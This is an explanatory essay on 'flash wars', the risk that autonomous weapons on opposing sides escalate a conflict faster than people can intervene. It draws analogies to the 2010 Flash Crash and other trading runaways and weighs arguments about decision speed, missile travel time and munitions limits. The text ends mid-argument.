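# Flash wars: whether autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict faster than people can stop it

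## What a flash war is, and the market crash that suggested it

A flash war is a conflict that automated military systems on opposing sides escalate faster than people can intervene. None is known to have happened. The name comes from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another drove American share prices down by several percent within minutes. People who study military technology then began to ask whether weapons could get out of control in the same way.

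The weapons in question are autonomous ones. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without any further human decision. Writers on the subject describe the human role by its place relative to a "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing:

- In the loop: a person must approve each attack. The American Predator drone works this way, with a human controller who decides when it fires.
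- On the loop: the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. More than thirty countries already had such weapons by 2018, according to Paul Scharre, in *Army of None* (2018). They use them to defend ships and bases against salvos of rockets and missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to approve every shot.
- Out of the loop: no person can intervene in time. Scharre's example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys one when it finds it, without asking permission.

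A weapon with a person in the loop is therefore not autonomous in this sense. Whether a supervisor is on the loop or out of it depends as much on how fast events happen as on the weapon's design. A supervisor who has a stop button but needs ten seconds to understand the screen is out of the loop for any event that is over in five seconds.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity of a conflict (heavier weapons, or more of them) or in its scope (more places, more countries). Leaders often escalate on purpose. Escalation is unintended when no responsible leader chose it, which can happen without any malfunction. If two governments each program their weapons to return somewhat more fire than they receive, the weapons can all work as designed and still produce a battle that neither government wanted. A flash war is a narrower category than an accident with an armed robot, because it requires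 systems on both sides, each responding to the other too fast for people to step in.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The market was already down that day, mostly because of worries about European debt. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures markets regulator, puts the main American indices more than 4% below the previous day's close by the afternoon. They then fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Nearly 8,000 individual shares and exchange-traded funds traded that day, and many of them fell and recovered in the same way.

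Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, recounts the sequence. At 2:32 p.m. Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund firm in Kansas, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a small futures contract on the S&P 500, the index of large American companies. It is an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a set date. Selling that many at once would have pushed the price down against the seller, so the firm followed standard practice and used a program that split the sale into small orders. Unusually, the program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no instruction about price or time.

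Many of the contracts went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within millionths of a second. As they usually do, these firms resold the contracts almost at once. Each resale added to the market's volume, and higher volume made the Waddell & Reed program sell faster. Too few buyers wanted to keep the contracts, and the price dropped 3% in four minutes. By then the fast traders were passing contracts among themselves, 27,000 of them in one stretch of 14 seconds, or more than a third of the number in the original sale. The original sale took about 20 minutes, although one that large would normally have taken hours.

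The program's design was flawed because it set its pace by trading volume, which its own sales helped to raise. As a simplified example, suppose each contract it sells leads to *m* contracts of trading within the minute, as the fast traders pass it among themselves. For every contract it sold in one minute, the program will then sell 0.09 × *m* more in the next. If *m* is 5, that is 0.45 of a contract, and the effect fades. Once *m* passes about 11, it is more than one contract, and the program's own selling is enough to keep speeding it up. The real market was messier, since other people were selling too and buyers were scarce.

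At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds. The IFM (2011), a futures-industry teaching institute, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed none of them. The E-mini hit its lowest price of the day at that moment and then recovered. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to grasp what is happening, so the pause presumably worked by breaking the chain of reselling and letting buy orders collect.

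But the safeguard covered only the futures. In testimony that May, the exchange's owner, CME Group, said the E-mini had stopped falling when the pause began and the stock market reached its lows later. During the crash, more than 20,000 trades went through at what the regulators called irrational prices, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled tens of thousands of trades.

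It is debatable how much one clumsy sale was to blame. Scharre thinks the same selling program might have done no harm on a calmer day. Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, was also manipulating the market. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, in order to move the price. That may have made the market more fragile, although his program was reportedly off during the steepest part of the fall. These complications arguably make the crash a better model for war, because crises between armed states also tend to come when everyone is already nervous and someone may be trying to deceive.

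### A runaway without an opponent

The other famous trading accident of those years looks similar but had a different structure. On 1 August 2012 (Scharre's book has 31 July), a program at Knight Capital, a firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, flooded the market with orders. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the cause to a technician who missed one of the firm's eight order-routing servers when installing new software. That server still held an old routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of order happened to switch it on.

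The routine was meant to break a customer's order into small pieces and send them out until the order was complete. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares to another part of the software, and never retested the old routine. The routine now could not detect that an order was complete, so it kept sending. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left holding billions of dollars of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold billions more that it did not own. It lost over $460 million getting out of those positions.

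People had chances to prevent this and, later, to cut it short. Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the emails were not designed as alerts and no one acted on them. When the trouble began, the technical team tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which set off the old routine on those servers too. Knight had no automatic control to stop the orders once the firm's exposure passed a limit.

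Scharre likens Knight to a runaway gun and the Flash Crash to a forest fire. Knight's orders moved prices, and in 37 stocks they made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. But no rival program was responding to each of Knight's orders with a bigger one. The damage grew until Knight's router stopped sending orders, and then it stopped.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) makes the same distinction for AI in general, between harm that comes from a single system and harm that comes from several systems interacting, where nobody can trace the cause back to one of them. The two kinds of harm need different remedies. A good off switch would have saved Knight, but on the afternoon of the Flash Crash, Waddell & Reed could have switched off only its own program. The military counterpart of Knight is one country's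 weapon firing when it should not. That could be terrible, but it would be a flash war only if the other side's weapons responded.

### Two booksellers and the arithmetic of a runaway

Two programs can cause a runaway by interacting, even if they are slow. In the spring of 2011, a colleague of Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91.

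Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, watched the book's page for several days and worked out how two sellers were setting their prices. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and was counting on its good reviews to attract a customer, so it needed a margin to cover buying a copy elsewhere.

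Together the rules made no sense, because each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. The price therefore rose by 27% a day and doubled roughly every 2.9 days. Early on, Eisen noted a bordeebook price of $3,536,675.57. Eight rounds of increases at this rate bring that to within about $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93, which the book reached on 18 April. Somebody had evidently noticed by the next day, when profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

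The gain of this exchange is 1.268. Gain measures how much stronger each reply is than the act it answers. Above 1 the exchange grows, and below 1 it dies out. If bordeebook had multiplied by 1.001 instead, the product of the two rules would have been slightly under 1, and both prices would have slowly fallen. Profnath always set its price slightly below bordeebook's, but both prices kept rising because bordeebook's rule more than made up for the reduction. A military that programs its weapons for restraint could likewise be drawn into escalation, depending on what the other side has programmed.

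The other number that matters is the length of the cycle, the time one round takes. For a constant gain *g* and a cycle of length *c*, the time an exchange needs to grow by a factor *F* is

*T* = *c* × ln *F* / ln *g*

If the book started at an ordinary price of $134.97, it would take about 51 rounds to reach the peak. At one round a day, that is seven weeks, during which anyone at either company could have looked at the listing and seen that the price was absurd. At one round a second, it is under a minute. At one round a millisecond, it is about a twentieth of a second, at most half the length of a blink. The gain and the final price are the same in each case, but faster rounds leave people less time to intervene.

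A dangerous runaway requires both a gain above 1 and a cycle short enough for the growth to outrun human reaction. The Flash Crash met both conditions. The booksellers had the gain, but their cycle was slow enough for people to react. Knight's system acted faster than people could react, but it had no opponent to supply the gain.

How short a cycle has to be for escalation to outpace people depends on the gain. With a one-minute cycle and the booksellers' gain of 1.268, a thousandfold increase takes 29 minutes, which might be long enough for a phone call between two capitals. With a gain of 10, it takes three minutes. A slow cycle helps only if somebody is watching, and the price of the fly book had passed a million dollars before an outsider happened to notice it.

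### Circuit breakers, and who can impose them

Regulators use circuit breakers to interrupt the cycle of traders reacting to one another. A circuit breaker is a rule or device that halts an automated process when it crosses a set limit, and stock markets have had them since the crash of October 1987. They do little to prevent the first error, but they are meant to stop it from feeding on itself while people work out what has happened. Regulators have not tried to prevent the reactions themselves, because traders will always react to one another and a rule against that would be a rule against trading.

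American stock markets now have two main layers of circuit breakers. The outer layer covers the whole market. According to the SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, it is triggered when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes at or after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The May 2010 fall would have crossed the 7% threshold.

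Halts like these are rare in the United States but used regularly elsewhere. South Korea's exchange stopped trading in the shares of its main index for 20 minutes on 15 October 2026, after the index fell more than 8%. It was the ninth such halt there that year, according to The Korea Times' *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes* (2026).

The inner layer, which regulators introduced in response to the Flash Crash, applies to individual stocks. Each stock may trade only within a band around its average price over the preceding five minutes. For a large company's shares, the band is normally 5% either way, so a stock that has averaged $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

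The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the body of exchanges that runs the system, counts 10,763 such pauses in 2025, or about 43 per trading day, up from 8,787 the year before. Stocks touched the edge of a band far more often than that, but about nine times out of ten they moved off it within the 15 seconds allowed before a pause.

The system is being extended to overnight trading, which five American exchanges chose to begin on 6 December 2026, according to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*. For those hours, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved wider bands, set 20% beyond the evening's prices. Trading in a stock that reaches the edge of its band at night does not pause automatically, but the stock's main exchange can halt it until the night session ends.

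These safeguards depend on authority over every trader at once. In a market-wide halt, the stock, options and futures exchanges all stop together, according to Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions*. JD Supra, a legal news service, reports that stock-index futures in Chicago stop and restart with the stock market. This prevents a repeat of 2010, when stocks kept falling while futures were paused. The new night-time rules also bind every open venue, so a seller cannot avoid a price band by taking the order to another venue.

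Because the exchange can halt trading for everyone, traders do not have to trust one another to stop selling. A firm that stopped on its own in a collapsing market would risk being left with the losses while its rivals got out, but a halt puts no firm at a disadvantage. Regulators can also undo some of the damage afterwards, as they did in May 2010 by having trades cancelled.

No exchange can halt two hostile militaries, and no one can cancel a missile strike the next morning. Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), an article in Foreign Policy, makes the first point, that battlefields lack the fail-safes markets have. Scharre also put the comparison to Bradford Tousley, a director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Tousley called automated trading a "great analogy" and agreed that war has no time-outs, but he doubted that a flash war would follow, since missiles and ships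 take time to travel. Scharre asked whether something like the Flash Crash could nonetheless happen between weapons when two armed forces are already facing each other and nobody can halt them both.

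## The view that autonomous weapons could escalate faster than people can react

Several researchers and officials think it could. They do not need to suppose that anyone wants a war, or that a weapon fails in some spectacular way. Their case rests on five claims, each fairly modest by itself:

1. The side that reacts faster tends to win engagements, so each side removes people from its decisions in order to keep up.
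2. Neither side can test its weapons against the other's in advance, so nobody knows how they will interact until a crisis.
3. Copies of a weapon share its faults, so one error can occur across a whole fleet at once.
4. Networks connect weapons to one another, so a reply in one place can set off replies elsewhere.
5. Nobody has the authority to halt both sides.

Together, these claims imply that a small mistake during a standoff could become a battle before anyone in either capital had heard about it. The evidence for them is uneven. Officials have talked openly about the pressure towards speed, international politics ordinarily has no referee, and shared faults are familiar from other software. But claims about how two large autonomous forces would behave towards each other are mostly inference.

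### The pressure to remove people

Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking official under Presidents Obama and Trump, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines make bad decisions, but make them faster. Scharre quoted the question in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Good judgement may not help much, because a weapon that picks slightly worse targets but fires two seconds earlier may destroy a more careful opponent before it can fire.

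In March 2016 Work said the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, except when things happen faster than people can react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. He told Scharre that the country would go further only if its adversaries did so first and it then found itself fighting at human speed against machine speed. He told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, that people cannot keep up with war at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines."

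A policy of "only if they do" can last as long as each side can see that the other is holding back, but autonomy is hard to see. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that it may be no more than a checkbox on a screen. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a military could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. Suspicion alone might therefore start the race.

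Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, favour a ban on autonomous weapons, and much of their case concerns the radio link between a weapon and its operator. Removing this link eliminates the delay between command and response, makes the weapon harder to detect, and leaves the enemy no link to jam. But a supervisor would also use the link to tell the weapon to stop, so removing it to gain speed also removes the supervisor's ability to intervene.

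Larry Schuette, research director at the US Office of Naval Research, gave Scharre a historical reason to doubt that restraint would last in a war. American naval officers said throughout the 1920s and 1930s that they would never wage unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. The Navy ordered it four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

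There is also pressure in the other direction. Schuette himself saw little need to go beyond weapons that a person aims and fires and that then guide themselves to the target. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that autonomous weapons could kill their own side's troops too quickly for anyone to intervene, which gives commanders a reason to keep people involved. And armed forces have had automatic air-defence modes since at least the 1980s but haven't used them much in war, as Scharre told 80,000 Hours. It is well documented that officials expect this competition and worry about it, but the claim that it will push people out of most decisions to fire is still a forecast.

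Combat could eventually move too fast for human decisions, a point some Chinese military academics call a "battlefield singularity", Scharre writes in Foreign Policy. Such fighting is also called "hyperwar". Scharre thinks it may be several decades away. He pictures thousands of drones on each side along a whole front, with commanders who, like a coach on the sidelines, can change the general instructions but cannot step into the play.

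Speed could also change what leaders do before anyone fires. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who published the article "When Speed Kills" in 2019, focuses largely on this effect. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes a talk in which he uses military history to ask how faster weapons under less human control would affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. He sees a potentially large risk to stability in a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports his observation that fighting at machine speed can bring faster victory but also faster defeat.

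A government that expects to lose within hours presumably has more reason to strike first. That strike would be deliberate, so it would not be a flash war, but the same fear could also put two forces on high alert, close together, with their weapons on permissive settings. An unintended exchange is most likely to start in those conditions.

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn that the need to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation. They warn that automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, could do the same. But they also expect that careful uses of autonomy in nuclear operations could prevent accidents and give leaders more time to decide.

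### An opponent nobody can rehearse against

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which two countries have deployed swarms (large groups of coordinated drones) near each other. A swarm that waits to confirm an attack may be destroyed, so its software has only a fraction of a second to evade or shoot back. The swarms could start shooting if the software mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or if an opposing drone swerved unexpectedly.

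They argue that neither military could test this encounter beforehand. Each can exercise its own swarm, but no state would let outsiders examine the software that runs its weapons. Testing one side alone is not enough because escalation depends on how the two sides respond to each other, as it did with the two booksellers' prices. Suppose that one country's weapons answer each attack with *a* times as much fire as they received, and the other's with *b* times as much. The gain of a full round is then *a* × *b*, and each country knows only its own number. A country that thinks *b* could be as high as 2 must answer every attack with less than half the fire it received (*a* below 0.5) to be sure of a gain under 1. If it returns as much fire as it received (*a* = 1), which sounds proportionate, the violence could double with every full round.

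Supporters of autonomous weapons have a decent argument that a military might accept such a low number. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so its programmers can have it hold fire in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot, and losing a drone means losing money rather than a life. But Altmann and Sauer expect pressure to use the swarm before the enemy destroys it. Much depends on how much of the swarm the enemy's first salvo would destroy, since a military could wait if it stood to lose a tenth but would be defeated if it waited and lost nine-tenths.

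In *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a Future of Life Institute interview, Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of emerging technology, questioned whether the simulations that militaries use to check a weapon would account for interactions between networked systems. This is a problem even among weapons on the same side. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists unanticipated escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the new risks of AI-powered weapons. A crisis between two armed forces that have never fought each other with such weapons would be a very unfamiliar environment.

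Altmann and Sauer cite the fly book and the Flash Crash as evidence that runaways happen. Both were real runaways, but they are weak evidence of how often weapons would do the same, since trading programs interact all day and mostly cause no crash. However, trading firms and regulators have had years of small failures to learn from, while two militaries might have no practice before their first encounter. Altmann and Sauer also accept that the mechanism would not operate against an adversary without autonomous weapons.

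### One fault in many weapons

People tend to make mistakes one at a time, whereas copies of a machine will all repeat the same error. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has studied the Patriot air-defence missile, told Scharre that a different person in the same situation would probably assess it differently. John Borrie, a disarmament researcher, calls the possible result of repeated machine errors "incidents of mass lethality".

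Suppose ten border posts all see the same glint of sunlight, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a missile launch and firing. If human crews run the posts and err independently, the chance that five or more fire is about one in 40 million. If ten copies of one program run the posts and always err together, the chance that all ten fire is one in a hundred. The average number of mistaken shots is 0.1 in both cases, so a safety test that measured only the average would show no difference. But the other side would probably take one stray shot for an accident and ten simultaneous shots for an attack.

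Real cases would fall between fully independent errors and identical ones. Human crews share training, orders and rumours, so their mistakes are not independent. Copies of a program see the scene from different angles, so they will not all make the same error. Shared software also has an advantage, because an engineer who finds a fault can correct it in every copy. This helps between crises, but not in the first few seconds of one. An enemy who finds the fault first can trigger it on purpose.

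The claim that copies of software share faults is about as well established as any in this argument, but any estimate of how large a fault would survive testing and then show up across a fleet in a crisis is a guess. Scharre argues that any system will fail at some point, so people should judge how much damage it could do then and whether they can live with that risk. He thinks asking whether the weapon makes fewer mistakes than a person is a distraction.

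### Two patrols on a border

Roff worries more about networks of armed robots than about a single one. In the example she gave Scharre, autonomous systems patrol both sides of the India-Pakistan border. Each country has given its systems some permission to escalate in self-defence and has linked them to other systems. She warned that this "could escalate very quickly."

She did not spell out the moves, but here is one way they could go, with invented numbers. Countries A and B each have 30 drones on patrol, each carrying one missile. Both countries have a rule to answer an attack with three times as many missiles.

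1. One of A's drones registers sunlight as a missile launch and fires one missile.
2. B's network detects the attack, and three of its drones fire.
3. A's network detects three attacks, and nine of its drones fire.
4. B's network detects nine attacks, and 27 of its drones fire.

The two sides have now launched 40 missiles, in just eight seconds if each step takes two. Only the first shot came from a mistake. Every later one answered a real attack, so perfect sensors would have made no difference after the first two seconds. B's commanders also could not easily tell whether anyone in A had ordered the first shot. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2026), a study from an Indian army think tank about a possible conflict between India and China, raises both problems, that autonomy shortens the time for decisions and that it hides intentions.

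But the patrols are almost out of missiles. B has fired all 30 of its own, and A has only 20 left, although its rule now calls for firing 81. Scharre notes that the damage a runaway weapon can do is limited by its range, endurance, sensors and ammunition, and this exchange would end within seconds for the same reason. It would be a serious incident, but no people have been involved so far.

For the fight to grow in scope as well as intensity, the links between systems have to bring in other weapons. Suppose A's rules also permit ground-launched missiles against the radars that guide B's drones. Those missiles would kill people on B's territory. B's air-defence network might then classify the strike as an attack on the country itself and send targets to aircraft and launchers farther back.

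Parts of such a network already exist. Khan (2026) reports in *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that India has automated air defences and counter-drone systems, and urges India and Pakistan to put guardrails around their military AI. South Asian Voices (2026) describes Indian air-defence networks that pass live tracking data to aircraft and ground units, which blurs the line between defending and attacking. India said it had used one of them, Akashteer, to stop Pakistani drones in May 2025. That fighting ended in a ceasefire after four days, so a networked air defence does not by itself cause runaway escalation. Roff's case also requires systems to share permission to fire, which is a much bigger step than sharing data.

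Governments sometimes announce in advance how they would escalate. In 2013, after a Chinese drone flew over the Senkaku Islands, which China and Japan both claim, Japan said it would shoot down drones that entered its territory. China answered that it would treat shooting down a drone as an act of war and strike back. People would have had to carry out those threats, and could have decided not to. If programmers turn a threat into a fixed rule, they remove that chance to reconsider. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a commander can give people a vague order such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war" and expect them to understand it. He is not sure that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way.

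Once the exchange had begun, each government could try to stop only its own side, and would need working radio links to do so. Stopping alone would expose its drones to an enemy that was still shooting. Altmann and Sauer discuss an agreement among the leading powers to limit or prevent encounters between swarms, but they doubt that any country with such weapons would sign it, because signing would mean giving up too much military capability.

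### How fast the replies arrive

The battle lasts only eight seconds because the patrols are close together. A missile averaging 300 metres a second crosses the 300 metres between them in one second, which leaves one second of each two-second step for sensing and deciding. If people needed a minute for each decision instead, the same four steps would take about four minutes, roughly thirty times as long.

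Weapons fired from the launchers farther back take longer to arrive. A missile that travels a kilometre a second needs a minute to cross 60 kilometres, however quickly a computer decided to fire it. People who claim that war will escalate at machine speed often confuse the time it takes to decide on a reply with the time the reply takes to arrive. Altmann and Sauer avoid this by placing their swarms near each other. *Unsettling the Stability-Instability Paradox* (2026), a conference paper on autonomous weapons in South Asia, points to the region's short times from launch to impact. But most of the linked replies that would turn a border skirmish into a war would have farther to travel.

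Altmann and Sauer say the flight times of Cold War weapons, 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles and several hours for bombers, gave people the chance to discover that an alarm was false. They fear that militaries in a hurry will give up such pauses. A military can choose to reply without checking, but a missile fired from the same distance will still take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

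## The view that travel time keeps physical war slow enough to interrupt

Bradford Tousley of DARPA raised this objection with Scharre. If a hypersonic missile needs 20 minutes to fly 700 miles, he said, then "it takes 20 minutes; it doesn't take 20 milliseconds." At least in theory, people would have those minutes to find out what had happened and respond.

Tousley's figure is a bit off. A missile that covers 700 miles in 20 minutes is traveling at 2,100 miles an hour, about three times the speed of sound. "Hypersonic" usually means at least five times the speed of sound, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts at about a mile a second. At that speed the trip takes just under 12 minutes, or 11 to 13 depending on altitude, because sound travels more slowly in cold air. His point still holds, since 12 minutes is about 35,000 times as long as 20 milliseconds.

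Scharre mostly agrees, even though part of his book is titled "Flash War". He thinks a physical war is unlikely to spiral out of control in seconds. He expects accidents with autonomous weapons to unfold over minutes and hours, so people could probably see what was happening and at least try to limit it.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours in late 2025, he was more specific about how long a war between highly automated forces would last. He guessed that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, that a back-and-forth exchange might take several hours, and that one side might have a dominant advantage in missiles within about ten hours. He thought a ground invasion would still take at least days, and perhaps a couple of weeks. These are guesses made in conversation, but simple arithmetic gives similar numbers.

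### What automation can shorten

The response cycle is the time from one side's act to the effect of the other side's reply. It has three parts:

*T* = *s* + *d* + *D*/*v*

Here *s* is the time it takes to sense the act, *d* is the time it takes to decide on a reply, *D* is the distance to the target and *v* is the speed of the weapon. Automation can cut *d* to almost nothing and can often reduce *s*. It doesn't shorten the travel time, *D*/*v*, which falls only if the military moves its weapons closer or buys faster ones.

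Travel times vary enormously between weapons. The U.S. Navy lists its Arleigh Burke destroyers at more than 30 knots, or 56 km/h. The Royal Australian Navy's *Mark 48* gives 52 km/h for the Mark 48 heavy torpedo, but Seaforces Online's *Mk.48 ADCAP torpedo* estimates 102 km/h. GlobalSpec, an engineering website, gives 880 km/h for the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile (a jet-powered missile that flies like a small aircraft). The Indian-Russian BrahMos cruise missile flies at close to Mach 2.8, or roughly 3,000 km/h at high altitude, according to BrahMos Aerospace's *Brahmos Missile*. The Minuteman III, an American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), reaches about 24,000 km/h when its engines burn out, according to the U.S. Air Force's *LGM-30G Minuteman III*. A typical speed for a small drone is roughly 60 km/h.

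| Weapon | Speed | Time to cover 200 km | Time over another distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | 56 km/h | 3.6 hours | 1,000 km: 18 hours |
| Heavy torpedo | 52 to 102 km/h | out of range | 8 km: 5 to 9 minutes |
| Small drone | 60 km/h | usually out of range | 10 km: 10 minutes |
| Subsonic cruise missile (Tomahawk) | 880 km/h | 14 minutes | 1,600 km: 1.8 hours |
| Supersonic cruise missile (BrahMos) | 3,000 km/h | 4 minutes | 290 km: 6 minutes |
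| Hypersonic missile at Mach 5 | 5,800 km/h | 2 minutes | 1,500 km: 16 minutes |
| ICBM (Minuteman III) | 24,000 km/h | not used this close | 9,700 km: 24 minutes |

These times are distance divided by speed, so they leave out acceleration and detours. A real ICBM flight takes closer to 30 minutes, because the missile starts from rest and climbs far above the atmosphere.

Suppose two countries have missile batteries 200 km apart, armed with subsonic missiles that fly at 250 metres a second, about the speed of a Tomahawk. When one battery fires, the other side takes 60 seconds to detect the launch, its officers take 300 seconds to decide, and its own missile then flies for 800 seconds. The cycle takes 1,160 seconds, or a little over 19 minutes. If a computer makes the decision instead, the cycle falls to about 860 seconds, or just over 14 minutes. Automation saves about a quarter of the time,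 but it can't bring a full cycle under ten minutes, because the missile's flight alone takes more than 13.

The exchange also needs several cycles to grow. If each reply is twice as large as the attack before it (a gain of 2), going from one missile to a salvo of a thousand takes about ten replies. Those replies take 3.2 hours if people make the decisions and 2.4 hours if computers do, in line with Scharre's "several hours", so the two governments have hours to talk in either case.

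The reassuring result of the first example depends on the missile being slow as well as on the distance. Over 1,600 km the same missile flies for 6,400 seconds, and automating a five-minute decision saves only 4% of the cycle. A Mach 5 missile covers the original 200 km in about 125 seconds. The cycle then takes 485 seconds if people decide and 185 if a computer does, so automation saves more than 60% of the time, and three automated cycles fit into ten minutes.

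Five minutes may also be too short for the human decision. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the US Army takes hours to turn a satellite image of a target into something its artillery can use, and that it would like to get this down to minutes. If sensing still takes a minute but processing and approval take two hours, the human cycle in the first example lasts 8,060 seconds. Automation would then make the cycle about nine times as fast, but it would still take 860 seconds because the missile has to fly. Travel time sets a minimum for the cycle, but a military far from that minimum today could speed up a great deal before reaching it.

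### Ammunition, fuel and factories

Larger forces also run out of munitions, as the border patrols did. *Arleigh Burke-class (DDG-51)*, a reference page on the American destroyer, lists 96 missiles in vertical launch cells. Some of those have to be air-defence missiles or anti-submarine rockets, but suppose two such ships, on opposing sides, carry only Tomahawk-like missiles. They fire at each other's bases and double the size of each reply.

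The salvos are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 missiles. The next would be 128, but the ship due to fire has only 54 left. With one automated reply every 860 seconds, the exchange reaches this point an hour and 40 minutes after the first shot. If the ship fires all 54, the two ships will have used 181 missiles between them.

A destroyer normally refills its launch cells in port. If the port is 1,000 km away, the trip takes 30 hours each way at 18 knots, a speed that gives the ship a range of about 8,000 km. It could go faster, but it would burn fuel more quickly. Other ships and aircraft could continue the fight in the meantime, but any that were not already in range would take hours or days to get there.

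Replacing the missiles takes longer still. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025), from the command that buys the missile for the US Navy, gives the price of a new one as about $3.64 million. It also reports that more than 2,300 were fired in combat between January 1991 and late 2025, an average of about 66 a year. The imaginary exchange would use nearly three years' worth of missiles at that rate in under two hours, at a cost of some $660 million.

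Faster missiles are scarcer, partly because they cost more. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* estimates that buying 300 intermediate-range hypersonic missiles and maintaining them for 20 years would cost $17.9 billion in 2023 dollars, or about $60 million each. That is a third more than comparable ballistic missiles with manoeuvrable warheads.

Small drones loosen this limit. Scharre points out that an army needs about 10,000 people to fly 10,000 remotely controlled drones, while one person could launch a swarm of a hundred autonomous ones. Copying the software costs almost nothing. People still have to build the drones, take them to the front and maintain them, but Scharre expects autonomy to favour much larger numbers. The cheapest drones have short ranges and are among the slowest weapons in the table, so for now most of the plentiful weapons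 could not spread a war quickly over long distances.

### Why automated war might be long

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, doubts for a different reason that AI will make war fast. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he jokes that war "at machine speed" is ten years away and always will be. He argues that over the past half-century, as military organisations have come to depend more on computers, they have had more trouble coordinating themselves and have got stuck in more long conflicts.

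Lindsay's explanation starts with the way economists divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI supplies prediction, which means filling in missing information from information already collected. A weather program can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. That part is judgement, which Lindsay thinks remains a human job. He argues that as prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, and both are scarce in war. Wars are rare and differ from one another, so there is little data to train AI on, and the people fighting them often disagree about what they want.

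A military that adopts AI therefore needs more people to collect data, maintain the systems and argue about what the systems should do. Lindsay thinks the idea of a person being in or out of "the loop" is too simple, because any real system has loops inside other loops. This source of delay is much less predictable than Tousley's. A missile's flight time can be predicted to within seconds, but nobody can say in advance how long two headquarters will take to agree on whose tracking data to trust.

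Lindsay also expects opponents to adapt. An army that cannot beat robots in battle can avoid the battle, attack civilians, move the war to a region without robots, or keep fighting until the other side gets tired. Fighting with robots also reveals little about how much suffering their owner will accept, which is one of the things people fight wars to find out. So AI could win some engagements quickly and still, in his view, make the whole conflict longer and worse for civilians.

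One of his main examples is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from one of its advisory panels and explained why in a 1985 paper. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it was needed, he wrote, and military software becomes reliable only because people keep repairing it in use. The armed forces had flown programmers out to ships by helicopter to make such repairs, but a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for them.

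I would not lean too heavily on this argument as a defence against flash wars.

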